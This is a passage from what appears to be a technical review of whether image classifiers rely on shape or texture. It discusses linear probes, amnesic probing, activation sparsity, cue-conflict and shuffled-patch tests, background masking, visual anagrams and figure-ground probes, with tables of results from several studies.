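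A shape probe scored 77.9% on the same layer of another AlexNet, which was trained on center crops instead of random crops. The probe and the retrained final layer are both linear and use the same kind of features. They differ mostly in their training. The probe was trained on cue-conflict images with 16 shape categories, and the final layer on photographs with 1,000 object labels. The features alone therefore don't determine whether a linear layer classifies by shape.

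Hermann and colleagues trained linear classifiers on frozen features from networks trained with different objectives. SimCLR, which the table includes, learns without labels to match copies of the same picture that have been altered by cropping, colour distortion and blur.

| Frozen features | Shape bias | Shape match | Texture match | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet pool3, labels | 33.2% | 18.2% | 36.5% | 53.1% |
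| AlexNet pool3, rotation | 51.1% | 20.6% | 19.7% | 36.6% |
| AlexNet pool3, exemplar | 31.7% | 12.7% | 27.4% | 32.5% |
| ResNet-50, labels | 21.9% | 13.5% | 48.2% | 75.8% |
| ResNet-50, rotation | 32.3% | 14.2% | 29.8% | 44.4% |
| ResNet-50, exemplar | 14.4% | 7.5% | 44.7% | 41.8% |
| ResNet-50, BigBiGAN | 31.9% | 17.7% | 37.7% | 55.4% |
| ResNet-50, SimCLR | 37.0% | 17.3% | 29.4% | 69.2% |
| ResNet-50, labels with SimCLR's alterations | 40.4% | 23.1% | 34.0% | 76.3% |

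Shape bias ranges from 14.4% to 40.4% among the ResNet-50s, although their final layers were all trained on the same labels. This 26-point range is about twice the 12.6-point gain Kirichenko and colleagues got by training the final layer on SIN instead of ImageNet.

The differences in shape match are smaller. The rotation-trained AlexNet is barely shape-biased, mainly because it gives fewer texture answers than the label-trained one. It gets the shape right only slightly more often. No set of features in the table led to a shape match above 23.1%, so changing the features while keeping ImageNet's photographs and labels leaves the classifier far below what a shape probe can achieve.

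### Decodable and used

A network uses a property of a layer if changing that property inside the layer would change the network's output. A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the property, because the probe's weights don't affect the network's output.

A classifier can also use shape to varying degrees. In the two-feature example, the old final layer gives shape a weight of 0.1. Setting the shape feature to zero lowers the score of an ordinary photograph from 1 to 0.9, so shape affects the score but not the answer. For a silhouette with the features (1, 0), shape alone determines the answer. A texture-biased classifier may therefore depend on shape whenever texture is missing, which could be how the networks that Kubilius and colleagues tested recognised about 40% of silhouettes.

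The cue-conflict test already shows that real texture-biased networks use shape to some extent. The GST dataset combines every texture with the 15 other shapes equally often. If shape had no influence on a network's answers, the shape match would have to be

(1 − texture match) / 15

For the ResNet-50 that Hermann and colleagues probed, which has a texture match of 44.9%, the shape match expected if the network ignored shape is 3.7%, and the actual shape match is 15.7%. For the AlexNet, the corresponding figures are 4.5% and 19.3%. Both networks therefore respond to shape, in the loose sense of whatever style transfer preserves from the object picture, but they use much less of it than a probe can recover.

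This calculation uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so it doesn't show which of the internal features that a probe reads contribute to the network's answers.

### Removing a property from the features

A more direct test is to delete the decodable information and see whether the network's answers change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed this test for BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. It starts with a linear probe for some property, such as a word's part of speech. If W is the probe's weight matrix, with linearly independent rows, the projection

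P = I − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W

removes everything the probe relied on, because W(Ph) = 0 for every feature vector h. Another probe may still find the property in the remaining directions, so the procedure trains a new one, removes its directions too, and continues until a probe does at most one point better than always guessing the most common label. The cleaned features then go into the model's own word-prediction layer.

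Deleting any directions from a layer can harm word prediction, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. In a second control, they gave the model the deleted property back as an explicit label and retrained the next layer. If word prediction recovers, the loss of that property can explain the harm.

In the first set of experiments, the word to predict was visible in the input, and the intact model got about 94% right.

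| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
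| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The model clearly uses coarse part of speech. Removing it lowers accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 for random removal, and accuracy returns to 97.3% when the labels are restored. A probe also finds phrase boundaries easily, but removing them does not make word prediction worse. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model may process this information in earlier layers, so the result applies only to the layer they tested. When they hid the word to be predicted, removing phrase boundaries did lower accuracy by about one point.

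The 87-point drop for grammatical relations is less convincing than it looks, because the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing as many random ones did almost the same damage. *Amnesic Probing* also reports that probe accuracy was practically uncorrelated with the effect of removal, but six properties are too few to estimate the strength of the relationship well. The result for phrase boundaries is better evidence that decodability doesn't imply use.

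*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes two ways to remove a property more precisely. Mean projection deletes the directions that separate the average feature vectors of the labels, and LEACE makes the smallest change that prevents every linear classifier from predicting the property. Both should damage unrelated information less than the repeated projections do.

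A version for shape would have to learn its directions from cue-conflict images, because shape, texture and object category are correlated in ordinary photographs, and a probe for "cat shape" trained on them would also pick up fur. In the two-feature example, a probe trained on photographs uses the direction (1, 3), and removing that direction turns every photograph into (0, 0), deleting both cues. A probe trained on cue-conflict images uses (1, 0), and removing it deletes only shape. One could then remove the shape directions from the features of ordinary photographs, feed the result into ResNet-50's original final layer, and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing random or texture directions.

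The last feature vector suits such a test because the final layer can only compute weighted sums of it. After removal at an earlier layer, shape information might remain in a nonlinear form that later layers could still use.

Neither the neuron removals by Islam and colleagues nor the single-channel test by Chen and colleagues did this.

### Keeping only the strongest activations

One can also leave all the weights unchanged and alter the activations that reach the final layer. *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (Li et al., 2023) does this with ordinary pretrained AlexNet and VGG-16 networks. In each feature map of a chosen layer, the method keeps the strongest activations, for example the top 10% or 20% of positions, and sets the rest to zero.

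The shape bias of both networks rose considerably. With 10% or 20% of activations kept, it roughly matched or exceeded that of the most shape-biased vision transformers in the comparison. Since the final layer was unchanged, its existing weights must be able to produce shape-based classifications when the balance of its input shifts. The old weights (0.1, 0.3) in the two-feature example can also do this, but only if the texture signal falls below a ninth of its original strength while the shape signal stays the same.

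The method could work because texture covers a whole surface and produces moderate activations at many positions, while a distinctive contour or part produces strong activations at only a few. Li and colleagues tested this idea by generating pictures that match VGG-16's activations. Pictures based on the strongest activations showed the scene's layout, while those based on the others showed mainly local texture. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because removing the strongest activations would probably weaken any kind of structure.

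The size of the effect is also uncertain. Shape bias varied widely between the 16 categories. For the comparison by category, Li and colleagues plotted the sparsified versions of the two networks that did best on the test images, which makes the gains look larger. As with the refitted final layers, the shape bias could have risen because the networks gave fewer texture answers rather than more shape answers. The main text doesn't report how accurately the altered networks classify ordinary photographs.

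In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18s with and without this operation on two sets of ten ImageNet categories. The networks with it kept 20% of the activations in one layer. On stylized test pictures, they were 55.4% accurate for the first set of categories and 59.7% for the second, compared with 49.3% and 52.4% for the networks without it. On ordinary pictures, they were more accurate by about two points.

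Li and colleagues then replaced all the kept activations in a feature map with their average, so that only the positions of strong activations could carry information about layout. On stylized pictures, accuracy was 56.8% for the first set of categories and 53.1% for the second. They concluded that the positions of activations matter more than their exact values. The result for the first set supports this, but almost all of the gain disappeared in the second set.

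### Content and style subspaces

Saha and colleagues looked for larger groups of directions that could be removed together. These groups are the content and style blocks of their learned map Q, which they trained on 640,000 pictures made by repainting 800 photographs in the style of each of 800 paintings.

A flexible map might create a separation where none exists, so the researchers repeated the training with shuffled labels. The selectivity ratios for Swin-Base stayed close to 1, far below their values with the correct labels. The original separation therefore reflects something in the features.

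For image networks, however, Saha and colleagues only tested which pictures are nearest neighbours within each block. This shows that one can isolate content from style, but not that the network's classifications depend on either block. As a next step, they propose deleting the content block to see whether object recognition gets worse while texture judgments do not.

Saha and colleagues ran this kind of test on small recurrent networks, which process their input over a series of time steps. Each network had 256 units and received noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a cue indicating which to report. The researchers first used linear regression to find the single direction that best predicted the motion signal, and another for colour. Each direction explained about three quarters of the variation in its signal, yet removing it changed the network's accuracy by less than half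 a percentage point.

It would be wrong to conclude that the networks didn't use motion or colour, since they couldn't have done the task without them. The information was evidently also available in other directions. When Saha and colleagues learned whole blocks of directions for the two tasks, deleting a block had a large and specific effect:

| Deleted | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
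|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion block | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour block | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the motion block contained nearly everything the networks needed for motion and little that they needed for colour. Deleting one easily decoded direction can make a property look unused when it isn't, which is why amnesic probing keeps removing directions until no probe can decode the property. An experiment that removed only the direction defined by a single shape probe's weights from an image classifier could therefore wrongly suggest that the classifier doesn't use shape.

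ResNet-50 would be a poor choice for the corresponding test of content and style. Its selectivity ratios were only about 1.2 for both, even with the most flexible map, so deleting the block for one would probably also damage information about the other. VGG-16 is more promising. Its ratios were 3.8 for content and 11.1 for style, and it was the most texture-biased of the four networks that Geirhos and colleagues originally tested.

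## Which kind of shape the probes detect

Researchers use the word "shape" for at least three things. One is the category of the image that supplied the content in style transfer, which shape probes on the GST dataset learn to predict. Another is the silhouette, the region an object covers, which the read-out modules of Islam and colleagues predict. The third is the arrangement of parts across the whole object, such as a head at one end of a body and a tail at the other. *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (2023) defines global shape in this third sense.

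A probe can predict the category without any information about the silhouette or the arrangement of parts. Suppose one of ResNet-50's last feature maps responds to contours that meet in a point, as at the tip of a cat's ear, and another responds to thin lines that fan out from a hub, as in a bicycle wheel. Each of a cat's two ears activates one of the ear map's 49 positions with strength 1, so the global average pool outputs 2/49 for the ear map and 0 for the wheel map. For a bicycle, the values are 0 and 2/49. A linear probe can tell the two apart perfectly from these numbers. Cutting the cat into pieces and shuffling them, while leaving each ear whole, doesn't change the pooled values, so the probe still predicts "cat" even though the picture no longer has a cat's silhouette or arrangement of parts.

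The BagNet-17 control makes it unlikely that the probes rely on details of up to 17 pixels, but an ear or half a wheel can be several times larger. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found signs that networks recognise the content of cue-conflict images mainly from such pieces. The categories that ImageNet-trained networks recognised well from this content tended to be easy for them in edge drawings, but not in silhouettes. These results are about the networks' own answers, and a probe might use other information.

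### Suppressing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues argued that the cue-conflict test does not measure how much a network depends on texture in ordinary photographs. A network may follow texture in the test because texture is more conspicuous there. Style transfer also spreads the texture over the whole picture, while the shape occupies only part of it. They suspected that the human results were biased too, since participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons.

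They instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 50 photographs for each of 16 categories, most of which a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which were about 75 pixels wide. To disrupt local shape, they used a 6 × 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely spares strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people saw each of the same pictures for a fifth of a second and chose from written category names instead of icons.

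The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals, for people and six of the twelve networks.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
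| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. Newer training methods reduce this reliance, as the two ResNet-50s show. Some newer architectures also reduce it, but EfficientNet relies on local shape as much as the older ResNet-50 does. CLIP, which was trained on pairs of images and text, comes closest to people. The pattern also depends on the training data. ResNet-50s trained on satellite and aerial photographs lost much more accuracy when texture was weakened, and those trained on medical images tended to depend more on colour.

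The first column may matter most for the shape probes. The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 83% of its accuracy after the 3 × 3 shuffle, so it can classify most of these photographs without using the arrangement of the whole object. If its features mostly reflect pieces smaller than 75 pixels, a shape probe on those features probably relies on them too.

The fall to 28% is harder to interpret. Patches of 37 pixels still contain plenty of information about the category, since BagNet-33 classifies ImageNet photographs fairly well from patches of 33 pixels. The ResNet-50 may rely on longer contours than the shuffle leaves intact, or the artificial edges between patches may disrupt its features. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such artefacts could affect their results.

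### The case for the older measure

The shuffle also suppresses shape more strongly than the smoothing suppresses texture. In a check on 800 photographs, with nearly the same filter, Burgert and colleagues found that smoothing left about 52% of the texture by their measure, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left 18% of the shape. A network that used both cues equally would probably lose more accuracy from the shuffle.

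*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* tries to correct for this imbalance by comparing blurring, which suppresses texture, with a grid distortion that suppresses shape, at strengths that make the categories about equally hard to separate. In this comparison, the networks relied more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what the unmatched comparison suggested. Other ways of suppressing shape or texture could give a different result.

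Even a perfectly matched suppression test would measure something different from the cue-conflict test. In the earlier two-feature example, the final layer classifies an ordinary photograph correctly from either cue alone, so a suppression test would show no dependence on shape or texture. But the same layer classifies by texture when the cues disagree.

The cue-conflict test also detects real differences between networks. A SIN-trained ResNet-50 is shape-biased on the same images, so the images alone don't determine the result. Shape bias correlates with Oliveira and colleagues' neuron counts, which come from different images.

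Kim and colleagues also measure a preference between shape and texture, but with different images and a different score. Their benchmark shows the two cues in separate pictures from 20 categories, ten that people recognise mainly by shape and ten mainly by texture. Each picture's score is 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct label among all the labels the network can give. By this measure, texture accounts for 49% of an ordinary ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 77% in the cue-conflict test. But Kim and colleagues chose categories and pictures to make the two cues about equally recognisable, so a result near 50% partly reflects that choice.

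They also object to considering only the labels for the test's categories. When they considered all of a network's labels, ImageNet-trained convolutional networks gave the shape category for 4% of the cue-conflict images on average and the texture category for 21%. Restricting the labels to the test's categories raised these figures to 20% and 30%, so many answers that count as shape or texture are not the network's highest-ranked label overall.

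### Removing the background texture

Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, tested how much background texture matters. They replaced everything outside the object with white in the original cue-conflict images, then tested an ordinary ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on them. The unchanged network's shape bias rose from 21.4% to 66.3%.

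They also report how often the network gave either the shape or the texture category, from which one can calculate the shape match and texture match for each version of the images.

| Cue-conflict images | Shape bias | Shape match | Texture match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 14.1% | 51.7% |
| Background white | 66.3% | 44.0% | 22.3% |
| Background a landscape | 55.2% | 32.5% | 26.3% |
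| Background white, object at half size | 87.7% | 50.1% | 7.0% |
| Background white, object at quarter size | 89.1% | 38.0% | 4.7% |

The shape match tripled, so the higher shape bias isn't just the result of fewer texture answers. At quarter size, the shape bias is highest but the shape match falls again. Wolff and Wolff expected smaller objects to favour shape, because the area that carries texture shrinks with the square of the object's size, while contour length shrinks only in proportion to size.

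A white background also makes the object's outline clearer, which could account for some of the change. This is less of a concern for the landscape version, which puts something other than white behind the object and still gives a shape bias above 50%. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, also found that removing the background texture consistently increased shape bias across 86 networks, by about as much as training on stylized images did.

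Earlier experiments filled plain silhouettes with texture and still found a texture bias. Wolff and Wolff attribute the difference to contours inside the object, which style transfer preserves and a filled silhouette lacks. If they are right, ResNet-50's shape answers depend heavily on internal contours. This would fit the finding that content in cue-conflict images behaves more like edge drawings than like silhouettes.

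### What this means for the gap between probe and network

If ImageNet networks are texture-biased in the original sense, their last layers give little weight to shape information that a probe can recover. If they instead rely on local shape in ordinary photographs, the probe may recover mostly the same contours that the network normally uses. The network would then fail on cue-conflict images mainly because those images contain so much texture.

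The second explanation is plausible for ResNet-50 because its global average pool covers all 49 positions, and the texture in a cue-conflict image appears at nearly all of them. If the object covers 20 positions, masking the background removes up to 59% of the texture signal and leaves the contours inside the object intact.

Hermann and colleagues' shape probe scored 66.2% on ResNet-50, about 50 points above the network's own shape match of 15.7%. The probe's score is only 22 points above the 44.0% on masked images. That comparison involves two different ResNet-50s, and a probe might also do better on masked images, so the true gap could be larger. Still, a substantial part of the published gap seems to come from the background of the test images.

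The background explains only part of the texture bias. With a white background, the ResNet-50 still gave the texture category for about a fifth of the images, and it gave neither category for another third. Kirichenko and colleagues also changed the shape bias by retraining only the final layer, which shows that the network's weights matter too. Both the background and the weights probably contribute.

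### Recognising an object by its arrangement

None of these experiments requires a network to recognise the arrangement of the whole object. Doshi and colleagues designed a test that does, using visual anagrams. Each anagram is a pair of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other.

A diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step, generated the pairs. At each step, the model made one prediction for the first animal and then another for the second animal with the pieces rearranged. The algorithm moved the second prediction's pieces back into place and added the two predictions together, so the same pieces had to form either animal, depending on their arrangement.

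The test used 72 pairs of pictures and nine animals. A network scored a point only if it classified both pictures in a pair correctly, so guessing would succeed for 1 pair in 81, or 1.2%.

| Network | Both pictures correct |
|---|---|
| BagNet-17 | 1.4% |
| BagNet-33 | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14, no labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, images and text | 77.8% |

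The low BagNet scores suggest that the seams between neighbouring pieces don't reveal the answer. ResNet-50 did better than chance but got only 12 pairs right. Some of its errors may come from the unusual pictures, which imitate paintings in simple black paint. But the ViT-B/16 and the SigLIP network are about equally accurate on ImageNet, so general accuracy can't explain the difference between them.

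For DINOv2, the score came from a linear classifier trained on ImageNet labels on top of the pretrained network, so it is close to a probe result. It suggests that a linear read-out can recover the arrangement of parts from newer features, even if the read-out was trained only on ordinary photographs.

Doshi and colleagues also compared representations across layers for three kinds of picture pairs: those with the same pieces but different animals, those with different pieces but the same animal, and those that shared neither. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, a large transformer that scored 77.8%, pairs with the same pieces had the most similar representations. Just after the middle of the network, representations of the same animal began to grow more similar, and by the last layers sharing pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, pairs with the same pieces had the most similar representations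 throughout.

The result makes it more likely that the GST shape probes on ResNet-50 relied on parts, although, as with the earlier similarity comparisons, a probe might still find the arrangement of parts in ResNet-50. DINOv2 seems to combine parts mostly in its middle layers. When Doshi and colleagues let each patch in one of those layers exchange information only with patches up to two steps away, the anagram score fell sharply. Blocking exchange with the nearby patches instead had little effect.

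A network can have a higher shape bias without being more sensitive to how an object's parts are arranged. Training on stylized images, adversarial training and keeping only the strongest activations all raised shape bias but had little or no effect on the anagram score. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports a similar result for a SIN-trained network, whose accuracy fell about as fast as an ordinary network's when pieces of the picture were shuffled or rotated. The extra shape neurons that Islam and colleagues counted after SIN training may therefore respond to contours and parts rather than whole objects.

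### Silhouettes in vision transformers

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses linear probes to test 25 vision transformers for silhouettes. Each probe classifies small patches of a picture as part of the main object (the figure) or the background (the ground). The probes were trained on photographs with a single prominent object and used the layer that performed best on a separate validation set. Patches containing both figure and ground were excluded.

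The researchers then tested the same probes, without further training, on copies of the photographs in which random textures or plain colours filled the object and the background. In some copies they also swapped the two fillings or split the object into two differently filled parts. A probe that had learned to recognise fur and grass should fail on these pictures.

They also made artificial pictures to isolate single cues. For comparison, they calculated how well simple rules would do, such as always choosing the region of a typical size or position. They then trained new probes directly on each kind of picture. The figures below are the percentages of patches the probes classified correctly.

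| Test pictures | Probes trained on photographs | Best simple rule | Probes trained on the same kind of picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 95.8–98.2% | 92.4% | |
| Photographs with random textures | 85.8–98.6% | 94.4% | 96.4–99.7% |
| Random shape surrounded by background | 78.7–98.6% | 72.1% | 96.7–99.9% |
| Convex against concave region | 55.5–73.0% | 55.0% | 87.9–97.7% |
| Stripes with parallel edges | 49.8–65.2% | 62.7% | 78.4–91.8% |
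| Symmetric columns | 50.1–56.7% | 52.3% | 60.7–81.8% |

The best network, BEiT-3-L, did slightly better on images with random textures than on the original photographs, but Islam and colleagues' read-out modules for ResNet-50 did much worse on stylized pictures. The measures, networks and ways of changing the texture all differ, so the size of the contrast is uncertain.

The retextured photographs provide weaker evidence than the surrounded shapes. On the photographs, a rule based only on area reaches 94.4%, and only 16 of the 25 networks beat it, although the rule has the advantage of starting from the correct boundaries. On the surrounded shapes, no simple rule exceeds 72.1%, and all 25 probes score higher. These shapes are also random, so the probes can't be relying on familiar objects.

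Probes for networks trained to recognise objects tended to lose the most accuracy on the new textures. The FlexiViT-B probe fell from 95.8% to 85.8%, but a new probe trained on retextured pictures reached 96.4%. The silhouette was therefore still linearly decodable from the network's features, and the probe trained on photographs had partly relied on texture. The same pattern is stronger in the last two rows. On the symmetric columns, the BEiT-3-L probe trained on photographs reached only 50.1%, compared with 80.2% for one trained on such columns.

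In most of the networks, figure and ground were easiest to decode from the middle layers. Probes on early layers were fairly accurate on photographs but close to chance on the controlled pictures. Testing only on photographs would have overstated how well these layers represent silhouettes.

A silhouette probe of this kind doesn't indicate the object's category, and it doesn't need information about how parts are arranged inside the outline. According to the study, it also doesn't show that the transformer uses the silhouette to classify a picture.

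### What a texture probe decodes

The term "texture" is no more precise than "shape". For the GST images, the texture label is the category of the picture that supplied the style, so "elephant" can stand for wrinkles, a grey colour or pieces of contour. People rarely name these textures correctly and often disagree about them. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to classify pictures and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For cue-conflict images, kappa was 0.73 for shape but 0.29 for texture. For Kim and colleagues' own pictures, it was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

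Kim and colleagues also found that the networks' accuracy on the texture cue correlated with their accuracy on edges and silhouettes, category by category. The texture cue therefore seems to contain some shape information, which a texture probe could use.

Two studies from 2026 compare networks with people on textures that don't come from object categories. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues used 5,640 pictures that people had sorted into 47 classes such as "striped", "woven" and "blotchy". They computed Gram matrices, the texture summary used in style transfer, at five depths in each of 12 ImageNet-trained convolutional networks. They grouped the pictures into 47 clusters by the similarity of these matrices and measured how much information the clusters gave about the human classes.

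Perfect clusters would give log₂ 47, or about 5.55, bits of information, but the best layer of any network reached only about 2.7. The information generally rose with depth, much as Hermann and colleagues' texture probes became more accurate in AlexNet's later layers. A linear probe might recover far more of the human classes because, unlike clustering, it learns weights.

The other study, *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026), compared VGG-19 with three vision transformers. It used natural textures and three kinds of artificial copies, from realistic ones to coarse black-and-white patterns. Fifty-one people each picked the odd one out from sets of three textures, two of one kind and one of another. The transformers had similar representations for the kinds that people confused. VGG-19 showed no significant correlation with the human results.

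The comparison rests on only six pairs of texture types and a single convolutional network. De Paolis and colleagues describe averaging the transformers' activations over all positions, but don't mention doing this for VGG-19. If VGG-19's activations weren't averaged, those for an artificial copy could differ greatly from those for its original even with identical texture statistics, because the stripes or spots would be in different places. Averaging the activations of both kinds of network in the same way would show whether the architecture makes the difference.

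A high score from a GST texture probe shows that a network's features distinguish the style pictures of different object categories, not that they represent texture as people perceive it. Training a probe on classes such as "striped" and "woven", and testing it on objects of many shapes, would come closer to measuring how well the features represent perceived texture.
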